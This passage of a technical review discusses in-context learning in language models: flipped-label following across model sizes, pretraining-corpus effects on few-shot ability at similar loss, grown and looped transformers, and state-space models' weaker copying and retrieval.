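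Their own results suggest that size is only part of the explanation. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell to chance but not below it. PaLM lost the ability after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. None of the instruction-tuned versions fell below chance, whatever their size, though they were better than the originals at learning arbitrary labels.

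A different kind of further training reverses this loss. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training on demonstrations with arbitrary symbols as labels, so the model has to work out what the labels mean from the prompt. At every size tested, the resulting models followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned ones, although this training included no flipped labels.

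Later papers disagree about whether small models can follow flipped labels. The evidence in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that they can't is weaker than it looks. With eight flipped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.5% to 47.4%, so it gave the flipped label slightly more than half the time. One flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points, so more than eight might have pushed it well below chance. The paper also reports zero cases in which models "override" the label's meaning, but it counts an override only when an answer matches both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

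Gao and Gao avoid the all-or-nothing question by measuring how strongly each influence pulls on the answer. They gave four Qwen3 models of different sizes the same twelve-demonstration prompts twice, once with natural labels such as "animal" and "food" and once with those labels swapped. Let $m_{\text{nat}}$ and $m_{\text{flip}}$ be the margins in favour of the label that the demonstrations call for. Then

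$$R = \tfrac12\,(m_{\text{nat}} + m_{\text{flip}}), \qquad P = \tfrac12\,(m_{\text{nat}} - m_{\text{flip}}).$$

$R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and $P$ is the part that follows the meaning of the words. The margin is $R + P$ with natural labels and $m_{\text{flip}} = R - P$ with flipped labels. All values are in nats.

| Parameters | Follows demonstrations ($R$) | Follows word meaning ($P$) | Margin with flipped labels |
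|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Both parts grow with model size, but the part that follows the demonstrations grows faster. In the smallest model they cancel almost exactly. The largest model favors the flipped label by a factor of nearly three on average, while the result at 1.7 billion parameters is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Larger models therefore follow flipped labels even though the influence of the words' usual meaning more than doubles, because the demonstrations have a greater influence.

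The same models contain heads that push against the usual meaning. When Gao and Gao removed these heads one at a time, the effects added up to 1.7 nats in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest. Of the quantities they measured, only this total rose with the flipped-label margin at every size, though four models from one family aren't enough to show that it causes the increase.

Instruction tuning had a milder effect here than in PaLM. It multiplied both parts by about 2.5 in the four-billion-parameter model, so their ratio hardly changed.

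These results cast doubt on the idea that the ability appears at a fixed model size. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed the flipped labels more often than chance, while a GPT-3 model about twenty times larger only reached chance. The tasks and scoring differ, so the comparison is rough, but training probably matters as much as size.

Larger models follow flipped labels more readily, but they don't follow the context more in every case. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) covers models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the largest were about four times as resistant as the smallest to false claims in the context, but twice as prone to copy arbitrary tokens from it. False claims may differ from flipped labels because a set of consistent demonstrations defines a task, whereas a false claim is only a statement that the model can disregard. Opposite changes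 like these could partly cancel in an average over ordinary text, so this is another way the token-loss difference might stay constant while models change.

### Different training data at nearly the same loss

Studies of training data usually report the overall loss, which is a third quantity. It averages the loss $L(i)$ over all $T$ positions:

$$\bar L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} L(i).$$

An equal improvement at every position therefore lowers the overall loss without changing the token-loss difference.

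In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether overall loss predicts few-shot performance. They trained versions of HyperCLOVA, a Korean model similar to GPT-3, on text from different sources. The models in the table all had 1.3 billion parameters, the same vocabulary and the same number of training steps, except that the encyclopedia model's results come from an earlier checkpoint because it later overfitted its small dataset. The team measured loss on 70,000 texts drawn equally from all seven sources. They reported it as perplexity, $e^{\bar L}$, which the table converts back to nats. The other columns show few-shot accuracy in per cent, with 70 demonstrations for film reviews and four for reading questions. Always giving the more common label would score about 50% on the reviews.

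| Training text | Overall loss | Film reviews | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 5.03 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| Community site | 5.14 | 57.8 | 3.1 |
| Question-and-answer site | 5.24 | 54.7 | 4.9 |
| Comment threads | 5.42 | 79.8 | 14.7 |
| Five public datasets | 5.42 | 69.9 | 30.2 |
| News | 5.46 | 50.7 | 0.1 |
| Encyclopedias | 6.31 | 53.8 | 0.7 |

The models with the lowest and highest loss were also among the best and worst at the tasks, but loss hardly predicted task performance for the models in between. The community-site model had the second-lowest loss and could hardly do either task, while the model trained on comment threads had a much higher loss and got 80% of the reviews right.

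The sources also differ in size, from 1.7 billion tokens of encyclopedia text to more than 150 billion of blogs, so Shin and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with 27 billion tokens from each source. The blog model then had a loss of 5.11 and 80% accuracy on film reviews, while the community-site model had a loss of 5.13 and 50% accuracy. This is the clearest evidence that models with similar overall loss can differ greatly in few-shot ability.

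Some of the weak models had some ability at the task but used demonstrations poorly. On sorting news headlines by topic, the news model scored 48 out of 100 with no demonstrations and only 14 with seventy. The demonstrations raised the blog model's score from 49 to 61. Training on relevant text thus helped the news model with the subject matter but didn't teach it to learn from a list of examples.

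Combining two sources sometimes produced an ability that neither produced alone. A model trained on both the question-and-answer site and encyclopedias answered 42% of the reading questions correctly, compared with 5% and 1% for models trained on each source alone. A model trained on the community site and news answered 9% correctly, although its loss was slightly lower (5.04, compared with 5.10). Shin and colleagues relate the successful mixtures to the idea that a model learns to learn from context when its training text requires it to make many different kinds of prediction. They didn't test this directly, and it doesn't explain why the other mixture failed.

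Within a single training run, overall loss was a good guide to few-shot performance. For the model trained on all the sources, few-shot scores rose as perplexity fell. This is only limited evidence of a specific link between the two, because training improves many abilities together. When models trained on different sources are compared, their losses also depend on how closely the training text resembles the test text. The encyclopedia model had a loss of 4.3 nats on encyclopedia text and 8.7 on comment threads, so its high average loss is partly due to the lack of informal writing in its training data.

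Shin and colleagues did not report the token-loss difference, so we don't know whether it would have ranked their models by few-shot performance any better than overall loss did. Within a single training run, it may well track few-shot performance less closely than overall loss does, since in Kapl and colleagues' models the difference declined while few-shot performance rose.

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) examined the related question of how a model's loss on one collection of text relates to its loss on another. Changing the training data changed this relationship, but changing the model's size or context length had a negligible effect, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. The paper compares only losses, and architectures with similar loss relationships can still differ in what they retrieve from context.

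### Grown and looped transformers

Kapl and colleagues' three largest models, described earlier for their ablations, are also useful to compare with every head intact. Once trained, all three need the same amount of computation to process a text. The grown model reached its full depth by copying layers during training, and the looped model runs some of its layers twice.

| | Grown model, relative to standard | Looped model, relative to standard |
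|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss from early to late tokens | Larger | Larger |
| Loss at early tokens | Higher | Higher |
| Loss at late tokens | Lower after about token 1,000 | Higher throughout |
| Few-shot score on maths problems | Higher, with a growing lead | Higher, with a lead that nearly disappears at eight demonstrations |

Both altered models began with higher loss than the standard model, especially in the first eight tokens, but their loss then fell more as the text went on. The grown model's loss was lower than the standard model's late in the text and on average. The looped model's loss stayed higher, though the gap narrowed. The looped model has fewer distinct parameters, so it may store less knowledge and have more left to learn from the text.

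The maths problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems for which the model writes out a solution. With eight demonstrations, the grown model led the standard one by about seven percentage points. Its lead widened with more demonstrations, which suggests that it used the extra ones better. The looped model's lead shrank, so the standard model must have gained more from the later demonstrations. Some of the looped model's advantage may therefore come from being better at working through a problem rather than from learning more from examples.

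The advantage also depended on the type of task. On nine multiple-choice benchmarks with five demonstrations, the grown model averaged 62.9%, the standard model 61.3% and the looped model 60.5%. The looped model had a higher token-loss difference than the standard model and did better on few-shot maths, but slightly worse on few-shot multiple choice. These differences are small, and each model comes from a single training run.

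Smaller experiments with repeated runs give more support to the idea that growing and looping favour learning from context. In one, each input contained strings that followed an invented set of rules, and the test used rules the models had never seen. Over four runs, the grown and looped models predicted the permitted next symbols better than a standard model, starting about 15 symbols into the first string. However, the looped model's layers were twice as wide in that test.

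In another experiment, the models labelled images of handwritten characters after seeing eight labelled examples. They could solve the training task by using the examples or by memorising a fixed label for each character. All of them first learned to use the examples, then relied on them less as they memorised more. The grown and looped models memorised less than a standard model of the same depth and kept more of the ability to learn from new examples. When Kapl and colleagues reassigned the labels in every prompt, so that memorising couldn't work, all the models reached nearly 100% accuracy, but the grown and looped ones did so sooner.

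### State-space models

A transformer keeps information about every earlier token and can attend back to it. A state-space model such as Mamba reads the text in order and updates a state of fixed size, so it must store a detail before any sign that a later prediction will depend on it.

A fixed-size state limits how much text a model can copy. To reproduce $n$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, the model has to retain $n \log_2 V$ bits. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 15,600 bits, and the requirement grows with the length of the text. Predicting ordinary text requires less memory, because a summary of the topic, style and recent words already helps a great deal.

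State-space models can match transformers on loss and still be much worse at copying. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) notes that the two often have similar perplexity on natural text. It also summarises experiments by Jelassi and colleagues (2024) in which Mamba, a state-space model, needed a hundred times as much training data as transformers to learn simple copying. In the same experiments, transformers with a tenth of Mamba's parameters beat it at retrieving information from the prompt.

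Newer models still have this weakness. A common test hides an out-of-place sentence in a long text and asks the model to retrieve it. In *Forgetting Transformer* (2025), transformers did this perfectly in the easier version of the test when the texts were no longer than those they had trained on. Mamba-2 and DeltaNet, which also has a fixed-size state, did poorly even at those lengths. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) introduces a method for improving predictions over long texts without recalling every detail. In its tests of three-billion-parameter models, a transformer with full attention was far better at this retrieval than all the alternatives, including the new method.

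*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) finds that Mamba can fail to retrieve information even when its state has enough room for it, so limited storage isn't the only cause of these failures. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* cites work in which initializing Mamba to imitate attention improved its copying.

Models that copy poorly don't always perform poorly on few-shot tasks. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* compared transformers with state-space models and hybrids that combine both kinds of layer, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. On tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming capitals, all of them learned from demonstrations. On tasks that require understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech, correct demonstrations helped the transformers, Mamba and a hybrid called Hymba, but barely helped Mamba-2 or Zamba2, a hybrid built mostly from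 Mamba-2 layers.

Attention layers alone can't explain this pattern, because Zamba2 has some and Mamba has none. Mamba-2 and Zamba2 also used the demonstrations, since wrong labels made them considerably worse and both could learn flipped labels. Different developers trained the models on different data, and the comparison did not match them on loss, so some of the differences may come from training rather than architecture.

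The models also differed in how they did the knowledge tasks. The researchers looked for function vectors in each model, treating the parallel units of a state-space layer like attention heads, and added those vectors to prompts without demonstrations. In the two hybrids, vectors from the attention layers raised accuracy substantially, while those from the state-space layers had little effect. The vectors barely changed Mamba-2's accuracy. The researchers suspect that Mamba-2 learns these tasks through another mechanism, which they did not identify.
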